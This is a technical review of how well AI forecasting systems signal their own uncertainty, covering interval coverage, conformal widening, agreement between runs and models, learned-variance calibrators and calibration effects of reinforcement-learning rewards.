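No model reached 90% coverage. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest with 79.1%, so the true value fell outside its ranges about twice as often as it should have. Grok 4 followed with 76.4%, GPT-5.4 with 75.3% and GPT-5.1 with 74.6%, and DeepSeek v3.2 was last with 61.5%. With 1,000 questions, each figure has a margin of error of roughly three points, which is too small to explain the shortfall but leaves the order of the leading models uncertain.

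GPT-5.4 had an average log score of 7.32, and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 7.00. A range that scored 7 from its width alone would have an upper bound about 1,100 times its lower bound, so most of each average must come from penalties for misses.

Qin and Andriushchenko report that newer models generally had better coverage than older ones from the same company. GPT-5.4's coverage was only 0.7 points, or seven questions, higher than GPT-5.1's, and GPT-5.1 had the better interval score. Naming a confidence level in the prompt helped more. When the prompt asked for a range without one, GPT-5.4's coverage fell from 75.3% to 68.2% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 73.6% to 67.0%. For the three models tested at 80%, 90% and 95%, coverage fell further below the target as the target rose. More reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.5's coverage from 65% to 73% but had no consistent effect on GPT-5.1's.

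Coverage was also worse for large quantities. Most models' ranges covered more than 80% of outcomes between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of those above 100,000. Part of this drop may come from sorting the questions by outcome. Surprisingly high outcomes are more likely both to be in the top group and to lie above the range, so even a calibrated forecaster would do somewhat worse there. Sorting by the model's median would avoid this, and a reviewer would know the median before the outcome.

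### Do wider ranges go with larger misses?

Coverage doesn't measure whether a model's ranges are wider on the questions where its errors are larger. A model could use the same width every time and still have 90% of its ranges contain the true value. For deciding which forecasts to check, how well width ranks forecasts by error matters more than coverage.

Qin and Andriushchenko plotted the width of each range against the distance between its midpoint and the outcome. Wider ranges went with larger errors for every model, though the strength of the relationship varied considerably between models. They conclude that models adjust their ranges somewhat to the difficulty of the question.

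The conclusion is plausible, but the chart is weaker evidence than it looks. It shows both the width of each range and the error as fractions of the true value, so that quantities of different sizes can be compared. Dividing both by the same number can create a trend even when the ranges don't change. Suppose a model gives a range of 80 to 120 on every question. If the outcomes are 100, 50 and 25, the relative widths are 0.4, 0.8 and 1.6, and the relative errors, measured from the midpoint, are 0, 1 and 3. The model seems to widen its ranges when it is wrong, although its range is always the same. Outcomes above 100 would weaken the pattern, so the size of the effect depends on the data.

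Using the midpoint makes the problem worse. If a model gives a median of 100 and a range of 10 to 1,000, the midpoint is 505, so an outcome of exactly 100 would count as a large miss on a wide range. The prompt had already collected medians, so an analyst could instead compare the log width of each range with the log distance between the median and the outcome. Neither measure requires dividing by the answer.

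In the same data, the number of times a model searched for articles also looks like a promising signal of error. Coverage fell steadily from about 86% with one search to about 65% with five. The models seem to have searched more when a question was hard, without widening their ranges enough to compensate. The extra searches themselves probably did no harm. On these figures, a reviewer could use the search count, which is visible before the question resolves, to spot uncertainty that the stated range leaves out.

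### Conformal adjustment

Ranges that are too narrow can be widened by the amount that past questions required. If GPT-5.4's errors followed a bell curve, its ranges would have to be about 40% wider to reach 90% coverage. Conformal adjustment calculates the necessary widening without assuming that errors follow any particular curve.

Suppose a builder has 99 resolved questions with a 90% range for each. For each question, she divides the lower bound and multiplies the upper bound by the same factor, and finds the smallest factor for which the range includes the outcome. The factor is 2 if the outcome was twice the upper bound, and below 1 if the outcome was between the bounds. She sorts the 99 factors and takes the 90th smallest. If it is 1.5, she adjusts every new range by that factor, so 100 to 150 becomes 67 to 225.

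If the next question is like the old ones, its factor is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible places among the other 99. It therefore has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th factor, in which case the widened range includes the outcome. By the same argument, a 99% range requires at least 99 resolved questions, because with fewer, even the largest factor gives less than a 99% chance of including the outcome.

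*LLMs are Overconfident* (2025) reports that on questions calling for rough numerical estimates, several models' 99% ranges contained the answer only 65% of the time on average. A conformal adjustment widened the ranges, raising coverage to 99% and cutting the interval score by 54%, even though that score penalizes width as well as misses. The paper proposes that the original ranges were too narrow because models behave as if they drew only from the middle of their own distribution, ignoring the tails.

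The method assumes that new questions resemble the old ones so closely that their order doesn't matter. Estimation questions suit it because one batch is much like the next, but forecasting questions often violate the assumption. Factors collected in a quiet year for oil prices will be too small in the first month of a war. Related questions also cause trouble, because one surprising election could fill the list with large factors. A builder who switches to a new model has to collect new factors, because the old ones measured the old model's errors.

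Even when the assumption holds, the 90% coverage is an average over all questions. With one factor for everything, a system like those in QuantSightBench would have ranges that were too wide for small quantities and still too narrow for very large ones. A single factor also doesn't help a reviewer decide which forecasts to check, because it adds the same amount to the log width of every range and so leaves their order from narrowest to widest unchanged. Separate factors for different kinds of question would change the order, but each kind would need its own resolved questions, at least nine for a 90% range and in practice many more for the factor to be stable.

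## Disagreement between repeated runs and between models

When a system forecasts the same event several times, the spread of its forecasts, defined as the variance of the probabilities, is a signal of uncertainty. The five runs on the OpenAI filing (4%, 6%, 7%, 10% and 30%) have a variance of 0.009, or a standard deviation of 9.5 percentage points. Without the 30% run, the standard deviation would be only 2.2 points, so a single outlying run can determine whether a question looks uncertain.

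### Spread within a model and between models

If a builder runs several models several times each, the total variance of the forecasts is the average variance within each model plus the variance between the models' averages. Suppose one model returns 20%, 30% and 40%, and another returns 60%, 70% and 80%. The variance is 0.007 within each model and 0.04 between their averages. The total is 0.047, and about 86% of it comes from the difference between the models.

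Runs of one model differ in both their reasoning and the pages their searches return. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), which describes a forecasting system built at the investment firm Bridgewater, gives an example of news that a search might miss. On June 27, 2025, Elon Musk announced that the Grok 4 model would come out just after July 4, and the market's odds of a release that year jumped to 95–99%. Suppose four runs missed the announcement and gave 75%, while a fifth found it and gave 97%. A reviewer would see from the spread that the runs had not all seen the same evidence. Taking the median, the usual way of pooling runs, would still give 75% and discard the only informed forecast.

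How much the runs differ also depends on the set-up. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) did the research for each question once and gave every run the same material, so their runs could differ only in reasoning. A builder can also bring the spread close to zero by turning down the randomness of the model's output, however little information the model has about the question.

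Models are trained differently, so comparing them can reveal a mistake that one model makes on every run. But if a question depends on a small company's accounts and no model checks the public register for them, they may all forecast 50%. The spread would then be zero even though the excess error was almost 0.25.

Spread may be most useful for forecasts near 50%, where the probability itself is least informative to a reviewer. Runs of 10% and 90% average 50%, as do two runs of 50%, so the predicted error of the average is 0.25 in both cases. But when the runs are 10% and 90%, at least one must be far from the best available probability, and their average excess error is at least 0.16.

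### What averaging removes

Aitchison and colleagues, whose company Mantic builds forecasting systems, cite an exact identity for squared error. For $k$ forecasts $p_i$ with mean $\bar p$ and an outcome $o$,

$$(\bar p-o)^2 = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i (p_i-o)^2 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_i (p_i-\bar p)^2$$

The last term is the spread. If OpenAI doesn't file, the five runs have an average error of 0.022 and their mean has an error of 0.013. If it does file, the figures are 0.794 and 0.785. The mean's error is 0.009 lower in both cases. Spread therefore measures exactly how much averaging improves on a typical run, but the identity is no reason to expect a larger error in the mean when the spread is larger.

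The distinction matters when deciding which forecasts to defer to a reviewer. Let $m$ be a system's average forecast over infinitely many runs, and let $p^*$ again be the best available probability. The expected excess error of one run is the spread plus $(m-p^*)^2$. Averaging removes the spread, but a reviewer would have to correct the second term. Spread can therefore help select questions for review only if the runs tend to disagree more on questions where $m$ is far from $p^*$. An analyst should test this by comparing spread with the error of the averaged forecast. A single run's expected error includes the spread by definition, so a correlation between those two would be weak evidence that spread helps with selection.

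In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, averaging ten runs of GPT-5.1 with web search lowered the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1417. If the single run was typical, runs on the same question differed from their mean by about 10 percentage points, and averaging unlimited runs would have lowered the score only to about 0.1406. More than 90% of the error would remain. Some of that would be excess error, since the model trained for consistency did slightly better.

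Averaging ten runs also made the model's forecasts that an event would happen more consistent with its forecasts that it would not, reducing the squared inconsistency from 0.047 to 0.011. If the inconsistency had come only from random differences between runs, averaging should have reduced it to about 0.005. Some of the inconsistency therefore seems to have been systematic, so averaging did not remove it.

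Estimating the spread of forecasts accurately takes more runs than getting most of the benefit of averaging them. Averaging five independent runs achieves 80% of the possible improvement, and averaging ten achieves 90%. But if the forecasts are normally distributed, the standard error of a variance estimated from five runs is about 70% of the true variance, and with ten runs it is still 47%. A developer could avoid the repeated runs by training a model to predict the variance.

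### The AIA Forecaster's ten runs

The AIA Forecaster runs ten agents that each search the news and forecast independently. Alur and colleagues tested it on 1,610 questions, made by taking each of 322 prediction markets at five dates. Its Brier score was 0.1258, compared with 0.1324 for OpenAI's o3 model and 0.1106 for the market price. Accuracy improved sharply from one run to five and only modestly from five to fifteen, as the identity predicts.

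They compared ways of combining the ten runs on a different set of 498 ForecastBench questions:

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One run | 0.1182 |
| Mean of ten runs | 0.1140 |
| Median of ten runs | 0.1138 |
| A model picks the best run | 0.1191 |
| A model combines the runs without searching | 0.1168 |
| A model searches to settle disagreements | 0.1125 |

A model that only read the ten forecasts did worse than their mean, because it gave too much weight to outliers. In the final system, shown in the last row, a supervisor model reads the reasoning behind each forecast, picks out the points of disagreement and runs new searches on them, for example to look up a base rate. It then writes a revised forecast and rates its confidence that the revision goes in the right direction. The system uses the revision only if that confidence is high, and otherwise keeps the mean.

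There is little evidence that checking the disputed facts helps, though it is a sensible response to disagreement. The supervisor improved on the mean by 0.0015, which is less than the 0.0017 difference between two estimates of the score for a single run (0.1182 and 0.1199). These results also don't show whether the questions with the most disagreement had the largest errors.

Disagreement with the market is more clearly informative. Alur and colleagues found that the best fixed mix of the system's forecast and the market price on the 1,610 questions gave about a third of the weight to the system and two-thirds to the price. This mix scored 0.106, better than either alone. For it to do that well, the system and the market must have differed by roughly 20 points on a typical question.

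The weights also give a rough estimate of the system's excess error. If the system says 80% and the price is 50%, the mix gives 60%, which implies an excess error of about 0.04. If the price is 70%, the excess error is only about 0.004. The weights have wide margins of error, and because they are the same for all questions, they can't show whether the estimate holds for the largest gaps. Still, a gap between a system and a well-informed outside source suggests that some of the system's error is avoidable. Few questions outside prediction markets come with such a source, which is one reason to compare several models instead.

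### An error correlation of 0.77

An early study, *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024), compared the median forecast of twelve models with that of a crowd of 925 people on 31 questions. It found no statistically significant difference in accuracy, though 31 questions are too few to rule out a sizeable one. A crowd is accurate when its members' mistakes cancel out. If models learn from the same web pages and search the same news, they may make the same mistakes, and their agreement would then be weak evidence that they are right.

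To measure how far models share mistakes, Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for forecasts on 568 resolved Metaculus questions, without search or written reasoning. Each forecast's error was its probability minus the outcome, so a 70% forecast had an error of −0.3 if the event happened and 0.7 if it did not. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77.

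The formula for the effective number of forecasts that share an event also works for models. If $k$ models have an average error correlation of $r$, they are worth about

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}$$

independent forecasters. For three models and a correlation of 0.77, this is $3/2.54 = 1.18$. Spiro prints "approximately 1.3", which doesn't follow from the formula in the paper. That formula compares $1/[k+k(k-1)r]$ with $1/k$. For these three models the ratio is 0.39, and three times 0.39 is again 1.18. The figure of 1.3 is $1/0.77$, the limit for an endless supply of models with the same correlation. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) describes a similar limit and attributes it to difficulty that the models share, which adding more models cannot remove.

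Spiro concludes that the three models act as "a single oracle with noise". The correlation alone is not enough to support this conclusion, because some of it would appear even if the models shared no mistakes.

### Errors that correlate without a shared mistake

Suppose the best available probability for every event in a set is 50%, and two forecasters come close to it. On one question, one forecasts 47% and the other 54%. If the event happens, their errors are −0.53 and −0.46. If it doesn't, they are 0.47 and 0.54. The errors have the same sign and nearly the same size either way, although one forecast was below 50% and the other above it.

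We can split each error into the forecaster's own mistake and the luck of the outcome:

$$p-o = (p-p^*) + (p^*-o)$$

The second part is the same for both forecasters and has a variance of 0.25 on these questions. If each forecaster's mistakes are independent and typically 5 points, they add only 0.0025 to the variance of each forecaster's error, so the correlation between the errors is $0.25/0.2525 = 0.99$. With independent mistakes of 20 points, the correlation would still be 0.86. If both forecasters knew the exact probability, they would make no mistakes, and the correlation between their errors would be 1.

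The effective number is misleading for the same reason. At a correlation of 0.99, averaging the two forecasts would halve their excess error, from 0.0025 to 0.00125, even though the effective number would make the second forecaster seem to add almost nothing.

Spiro's results nevertheless contain evidence of shared mistakes. The scores, average biases and correlations imply that each model's error has a variance of about 0.163, of which two models share about 0.125. Luck, meaning irreducible uncertainty about the outcomes, can account for at most 0.084 of that, apart from sampling error, because the Metaculus community had a Brier score of 0.084 on the same questions. If the models shared only luck, their errors would have a correlation of at most about 0.52. At least 0.041 of the shared variance must therefore come from common mistakes, which here include missing the same news. The correlation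 between the mistakes themselves would then be between 0.52 and 0.77.

This estimate is rough because the models may have seen some of the answers in training. They answered in 2025, and some of the questions had resolved as early as 2019. Spiro repeated the analysis without 154 questions that all three models got right with extreme confidence, and the average correlation was 0.78. This may also have removed questions that were just easy.

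The models' average bias is clearer evidence. All three overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 percentage points for Claude, 12 for GPT-4o and 14 for Gemini. With 568 independent questions, luck would typically cause an error of only 1 or 2 points. Schoenegger and colleagues had already found the same bias in twelve models, whose average forecast was well above 50% although only about half of the events happened. Models that share this bias will agree with each other on many events that don't happen.

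Spiro also found that the models overestimated roughly the same topics as human forecasters did before ChatGPT, with a correlation of 0.87 across five topics. Spiro suggests that the models inherited people's biases from their training data. This is plausible, but people and models faced many of the same outcomes, so a run of surprises would have biased both in the same direction. The main comparison has the same flaw. The human figure for technology also comes from only 16 questions.

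A better test would compare the models' forecasts with a good reference forecast instead of the outcome. If the community forecast is 30% and two models give 45% and 50%, both models are probably too high, whatever happens later. Mistakes in the community forecast would also create some correlation between the models' measured errors, so the reference must be considerably more accurate than the models.

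Although the three models shared mistakes, Spiro's figures imply that averaging their forecasts would give a Brier score of about 0.150, compared with 0.161 for Claude, the best of them, and 0.175 for a typical one. This reduction of about 15% from the typical model's score is larger than the one achieved by combining ten runs of GPT-5.1 on other questions. Much of the remaining error may be due to chance, which no combination of models could remove.

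### Choosing models that disagree

Aitchison and colleagues tested which models to combine when a system is limited to five forecasts per question. They tried 101 ways of dividing the forecasts among five models on 113 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus bot tournament. The best division used two forecasts from a version of GPT-OSS-120B that they had trained for forecasting, and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

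Grok 4 ranked only third in accuracy, but leaving it out of the combined forecast lowered the score the most, by about 1.7 points on a scale where a 50% forecast scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini lowered the score by less than 0.1, because the two gave similar forecasts and each could replace the other. The best combination was chosen from 101 using 113 questions, so its score partly reflects luck, and the results have no confidence intervals. Still, they suggest that agreement between GPT-5 and Gemini is often weak evidence that a forecast is right, and that a reviewer would learn more from whether Grok agreed.

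Averaging in a weaker model can also improve a forecast. The identity implies that the average of two models beats the better one if their mean squared difference is more than twice the gap between their Brier scores. If the models score 0.16 and 0.17, their forecasts must typically differ by more than 14 percentage points for the average to beat the better model.

Peng and colleagues tested 1,121 pairs of models on ForecastBench, in 16 groups, leaving out the strongest model in each group. A plain average of the pair's forecasts did at least as well as the better of the two models in 66% of pairs, but matched or beat the group's strongest model in only 6%. With weights learned from other forecasts, that 6% rose to 28%, and 11 of the 16 groups had at least one such pair. Combining more than two models hardly helped. At least one combination matched or beat the strongest model in 12 groups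 with three models, and in 11 groups with either four or five.

Peng and colleagues identified the successful pairs from the test results, so a builder can't use these results to pick a successful pair in advance. They also divided the forecasts at random, so parts of the same combination question could end up in both the training and the test data, which may make the learned weights look better than they are. The results do show that models make partly different mistakes. Peng and colleagues cite work by Douven that found that disagreement between models is an important source of the improvement from combining them. If that holds up, spread contains information that a plain average leaves out.

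### Close agreement on World Cup matches

Forecasts of football matches show that models can agree closely and still have large errors. *LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026) had seven models forecast all 104 matches of the 2026 World Cup before they were played. For each match, a model gave the probability of each team winning and of a draw. The Brier score added the squared errors for the three outcomes, so it could range from 0 to 2, and equal probabilities would score 0.667.

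The models' probabilities had an average correlation of 0.943. The formula for the effective number requires a correlation between errors, such as Spiro's 0.77, so this correlation between forecasts can't be used in it. Averaging the seven models improved the score by only 0.0047 because they disagreed so little. A gain of that size means that their forecasts for each outcome typically differed from the average by about 4 points.

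The models scored between 0.506 and 0.546, so their errors were large despite their agreement. A reviewer may have been able to remove little of this error, because most of it probably came from the unpredictability of football. Gemini's forecasts two hours before kickoff, made with web search, scored 0.497, about the same as the bookmakers' closing odds at 0.498. The models could also all copy betting odds. Their explanations mentioned markets or odds 60 percentage points more often with web search than without it.

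The models' own confidence ratings would have been more informative to a reviewer. When Schröder and colleagues ranked the ratings separately for each model and set-up, the average Brier score fell from 0.620 in the least confident group to 0.423 in the most confident. The ratings may simply have reflected the probabilities, with higher confidence in matches that had a clear favourite.

### Questions with fixed answers

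Disagreement is easier to interpret when a question has one correct answer. If a model gives 26 and then 31 as the answer to a sum, at least one must be wrong, but forecasts of 60% and 70% may both be reasonable.

*When Models Hesitate* (Arana, Carandang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 130 tasks, running each task five times per model. It took the most common answer as the model's final answer and measured disagreement by the entropy of the five answers, which is zero when all five match, 0.50 when four match and one differs, and 0.67 when they split three to two. Most correct answers had an entropy of zero, while wrong ones were often around 0.5.

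The area under the ROC curve for using unstable answers to detect wrong ones ranged from 0.64 for GPT-4o to 0.80 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. By type of task, it was 0.96 on instructions that a program could check, such as writing a sentence without digits, but only 0.68 on school mathematics and 0.66 on multiple-choice questions. So even on questions with fixed answers, instability predicted mistakes only moderately well for two of the three types of task. Repeating a question can't reveal a mistake that the model makes all five times.

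### Spread in weather and economic forecasts

Since the early 1990s, weather services have run a model many times from slightly different starting conditions and treated wide disagreement between the runs, called spread, as a warning. Meteorologists found that spread predicts the average size of errors over many days fairly well, but predicts the error on any one day much less well. The runs also tend to differ too little, so the actual weather falls outside their range too often.

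Economists use disagreement between professional forecasters in a similar way. *Can LLM Improve for Expert Forecast Combination?* (2025) measures it as the standard deviation of the experts' forecasts and hypothesizes that accuracy falls when disagreement is high. It also cautions that the relationship may not be linear, since moderate disagreement can reflect a healthy variety of methods.

The weather precedent doesn't carry over directly to language models, because a weather run produces an outcome, such as rain or no rain, while a language-model run produces a probability. If 25 of 50 weather runs produce rain, the forecast is 50% and the variance of the outcomes is 0.25, which equals the predicted error of a 50% forecast. If 50 language-model runs all give a 50% chance of rain, the predicted error is still 0.25, but the variance between runs is zero.

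## Models trained to predict uncertainty

Repeated runs cost money and can all produce the same poor forecast. Developers could instead train a second model to estimate how uncertain each forecast is. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) presents one called the Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator, which takes a question and another system's forecast and produces a corrected forecast and a measure of uncertainty.

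### A distribution over the probability

The calibrator is a fine-tuned copy of Llama-3.2-1B, a very small language model. It takes only the question and the forecaster's probability as input, so it works with any forecaster, including commercial models that outsiders cannot inspect. Adding the forecaster's reasoning to the input hardly changed the results.

The output is a distribution over the event's probability. In the simplest version this is a Beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two positive numbers, $a$ and $b$. Its mean $m$ and variance $v$ are

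$$m = \frac{a}{a+b}, \qquad v = \frac{m(1-m)}{a+b+1}$$

The mean of the calibrator's predicted distribution is the new forecast, and the variance measures its uncertainty. Beta(3,2) and Beta(30,20) both have a mean of 60%, but the first has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points and the second about 7. The full calibrator combines five Beta distributions, so it can also represent opinion split between, say, 10% and 80%.

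### Why outcomes cannot determine the variance

If the builder trains the calibrator only on outcomes, using the log score, the loss for a given outcome depends only on the distribution's mean, $m$, because that is the probability it assigns to the event. Beta(3,2) and Beta(30,20) both have a mean of 0.6, so both lose 0.51 if the event happens and 0.92 if it doesn't, and training doesn't favor either one. Statisticians call this an identifiability problem. More questions with one outcome each wouldn't solve it, because the losses would still depend on the mean alone, although Dai and colleagues describe it as a problem of limited data.

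Averaging the score over the distribution causes a different problem. For the Brier score that average is $(m-o)^2 + v$, so training can always lower it by shrinking the variance, which ends up at zero. Developers can prevent this by penalizing distributions that stray from a wide starting one, but then the penalty decides the width. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024) derives where such training ends. With a flat starting distribution, a penalty of weight $\lambda$ and a true probability $p^*$, the result is

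$$a = 1 + \frac{p^*}{\lambda}, \qquad b = 1 + \frac{1-p^*}{\lambda}$$

The sum $a+b$ is $2 + 1/\lambda$ on every question. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, the sum is 12 for both a coin toss and a company's unread accounts, so the variance adds no information to the mean.

*On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) concludes that no loss function seems to reward honest reports of uncertainty about a probability the way the Brier and log scores reward honest probabilities. Training would need observed probabilities, which nobody has. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, add that uncertainty learned this way can at best rank questions, because its size has no fixed meaning.

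To demonstrate the problem, Dai and colleagues used 30,000 artificial questions of three kinds, for which they knew the true distributions. They trained a small network on outcomes alone, then on outcomes and simulated human forecasts. The table gives standard deviations in percentage points, calculated from the parameters they report.

| True distribution | True value | Outcomes only | Outcomes and simulated forecasts |
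|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(50,10) | 5 | 25 | 5 |
| Beta(5,5) | 15 | 32 | 15 |
| Beta(10,50) | 5 | 23 | 6 |

With outcomes alone, the predicted means were within about 7 points of the truth, but the predicted widths were badly wrong. Adding simulated forecasts corrected the widths because those forecasts were drawn at random from the true distributions. Real people's forecasts might not have the right spread.

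### What the human forecasts measure

The real calibrator gets the missing information from two forecasting platforms. One of them, Metaculus, provides a histogram of its users' forecasts on each question, and Dai and colleagues added a loss term that penalizes any mismatch between this histogram and the calibrator's distribution.

Polymarket has prices but no list of personal forecasts, so the histogram for each of its markets shows the price between opening and closing. This measures movement over time. The histogram is narrow if the price stays at 40% for a month, even if traders disagree strongly, and wide if everyone agrees on 10% until a court ruling and on 90% afterwards. Polymarket supplied about 58% of the training questions and 74% of the test questions, so the calibrator learned more from price movements than from disagreement among people.

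The size of a market's price movements also depends closely on its current price. If the prices are calibrated, the squared price changes between now and settlement have an expected sum of $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the current price. A market at 50% should therefore move much more than one at 3%, even if traders have researched both equally well. Much of the movement comes from news that arrives after the forecast, which a reviewer could not have looked up.

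### How much the forecasts improved

Dai and colleagues trained the calibrator on 7,824 questions that resolved before April 2025 and tested it on 1,614 that resolved between August 2025 and January 2026. These are the results with forecasts from Claude Sonnet 4. The AUC is the chance that an event that happened received a higher probability than one that did not.

| Forecast | Brier score | AUC | ECE |
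|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's stated probability | 0.146 | 0.723 | 0.104 |
| Average of three runs | 0.143 | 0.736 | 0.100 |
| Platt scaling | 0.129 | 0.723 | 0.034 |
| Calibrator, outcomes only | 0.128 | 0.732 | 0.036 |
| Calibrator, outcomes and human forecasts | 0.125 | 0.742 | 0.027 |
| Human crowd | 0.061 | 0.958 | 0.055 |

17% of the test events happened, so a forecast of 17% on every question would have scored 0.141, better than Claude. Much of the improvement probably came from lowering forecasts that were too high. Platt scaling achieved about four-fifths of the improvement.

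The calibrator beat the better of two standard corrections by a small margin, between 0.003 and 0.007, for all seven forecasting models in the study. Unlike Platt scaling, it takes the question into account, so it can treat two forecasts of 40% differently. That lets it reduce grouping loss and explains how it can raise the AUC. Most of its information comes from the larger model. Without that model's initial forecast, it scored 0.140, about the same as a constant forecast of 17%.

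The crowd's score of 0.061 isn't a fair target for the language models, because the crowd had access to news and the models didn't. Dai and colleagues calculated the crowd's score from its mean forecast. If that mean covers the same period as the Polymarket histograms, it also includes prices from shortly before the markets closed.

They also applied the calibrator, without retraining it, to 3,208 questions from Kalshi, more than half of them about financial markets. It lowered the Brier score of Qwen3-32B's forecasts from 0.238 to 0.228. Platt scaling raised the score to 0.251, slightly worse than forecasting 50% every time, probably because it was fitted to questions that mostly resolved to "no". The calibrator seems to have transferred better because it could detect a different kind of question. The Kalshi test covers only the corrected forecasts, so it doesn't show whether the variance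 still predicts error on a new platform.

### Three signals compared

On the main test set, Dai and colleagues compared the learned variance with the model's stated confidence in its probability, on a scale from 0 to 1, and with the variance across repeated runs. For each signal, they sorted the questions from least to most uncertain and plotted the average Brier score in a moving window of 300 questions.

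Error did not generally fall as stated confidence rose, and the curve was noisy. Variance between runs was more informative, but it did little to distinguish among the most uncertain questions. Learned variance rose steadily with error for every forecasting model, and the curves resembled the corresponding one for human forecasts. Dai and colleagues conclude that learned variance is the most reliable of the three signals.

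The comparison uses charts, without rank correlations or confidence intervals, and the 1,614 questions make up only about five non-overlapping windows of 300. It also puts variance between runs at a disadvantage by estimating it from only three runs for Claude and ten for the other models. With so few runs, some questions rank as highly uncertain only by chance, which would flatten the high-uncertainty end of the curve.

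A more serious problem is that variance depends on the mean, $m$. If the calibrator gave every question the same $a+b$, say 9, the variance would always be exactly a tenth of $m(1-m)$. A plot of error against variance would rise steadily for any well-calibrated forecaster, even though the variance would add no information beyond the forecast itself. Dai and colleagues do not control for the mean, so their chart does not rule this out. The same effect could explain the order of the three signals. Learned variance depends on $m(1-m)$ by formula, the variance between runs tends to follow it more loosely, and a confidence rating need not follow it at all.

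Dai and colleagues require $a$ and $b$ to be greater than 1 to avoid extreme forecasts, which strengthens the link between the mean and the spread. A single Beta distribution with a mean of 5% then cannot have a standard deviation above about 5 points, whereas one with a mean of 50% can reach 29. A mixture of five Beta distributions can exceed these limits, for instance by giving a small weight to probabilities near 100%, so the calibrator's distribution could in principle convey more than its mean does.

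The calibrator shows little sign of having learned the shape of the human histograms. Dai and colleagues measure the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, for which lower is better. With Claude's forecasts, the divergence averaged 9.0 after training on outcomes alone and 8.8 after training on human forecasts as well. The improvement was larger for the other models, but their divergence remained above 9. A flat distribution would score at most $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ against a histogram with 100 bins. Unless they calculated the test figure differently from the training loss, the calibrator's distributions matched the histograms less well than a flat distribution would have.

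### What a good variance would predict

Even if the calibrator's distributions were exactly right, a larger variance would not mean a larger realised error among forecasts with the same mean. The expected error of the mean forecast is

$$m(1-m) = \text{average of } p(1-p) + v$$

where the average is over the probabilities $p$ in the distribution. If those are the possible values of the best available probability, the average of $p(1-p)$ is irreducible uncertainty and $v$ is the expected excess error. For Beta(3,2), the total of 0.24 consists of 0.20 irreducible uncertainty and 0.04 excess error. For Beta(30,20), the total is again 0.24, but less than 0.005 of it is excess.

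From a correct variance, a reviewer would therefore know how much of the error better work could remove, which is more useful to her than knowing the total. To test this, an analyst should take questions with nearly the same mean and check whether forecasts with a larger variance lie further from a better reference forecast made at the same time. Plotting variance against the Brier score cannot test it. Dai and colleagues already have human forecasts for the test questions, so they could try this without collecting new data if they used only forecasts made by the time the model made its own.

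### How training on outcomes can cause overconfidence

Developers can also train the forecasting model on resolved questions so that its stated probabilities better predict error. They usually use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to each question, a scoring rule rewards each answer according to the outcome, and training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely.

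One popular version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), also divides each answer's difference from the average reward by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found that this step makes models badly overconfident. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, and the model gives two answers, 80% and 90%. Under the log score, the 90% answer scores 0.12 higher than the 80% answer if the event happens and 0.69 lower if it doesn't. The average difference is $0.8 \times 0.12 - 0.2 \times 0.69 = -0.04$, so training should favour 80%. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the gain and the loss equally large. Because the 90% answer scores higher four times out of five, training then favours it. The same thing happens when the two answers are 90% and 95%.

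In a simulation, the forecasts moved to 1% or 99%, depending on which side of 50% the true probability lay. Bereket and Leskovec then trained Qwen3-4B on real laboratory experiments to predict whether disturbing a particular gene would strongly affect a cell. The expected calibration error was 0.29 with the division and 0.04 without it. The share of forecasts on the right side of 50% was 67% with the division and 68% without it. A developer who checked only accuracy would therefore have missed the problem, but a reviewer would have noticed it because a system that always forecasts 1% or 99% has the same predicted error on every question.

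### A reward for saying "Unknown"

In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained OpenForecaster, an 8-billion-parameter model, without this division. They used about 52,000 questions generated from news articles, such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister. The model gives one answer and the probability $q$ that the answer is right.

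They compared three rewards. The first depended only on whether the answer was correct, not on the stated confidence $q$, and the model became so overconfident that it would have scored better by always giving a confidence of zero. The second was a form of the Brier score, $1-(1-q)^2$ for a right answer and $-q^2$ for a wrong one. If the answer has a chance $c$ of being right, the expected reward is $2cq - q^2$, which reaches its maximum of $c^2$ when the model states $q = c$.

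That leaves the model little reason to try hard questions. A guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.0025 on average, while answering "Unknown" with no confidence earns zero. The model trained this way answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. Chandak and colleagues then added 1 to the reward for every right answer. The same guess now earns 0.0525 on average, and reporting $q$ honestly still earns the highest expected reward. The share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%, and accuracy rose with no worsening of the Brier score.

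A reviewer who ranked these answers by $q(1-q)$ would leave "Unknown" until last, because an answer that is certainly wrong and given with zero confidence has no squared error, even though it is useless. For open-ended questions, the reviewer should look for low values of $q$ instead.

Training can make a model's confidence a better warning of error even when its answers remain wrong. One test question asked which country would face a new 25% American tariff. The model answered incorrectly with 85% confidence before training, 60% midway through, and 30% later. Chandak and colleagues chose this example as an illustration, but the model's calibration also improved on their test set and on general-knowledge and science questions unrelated to forecasting.

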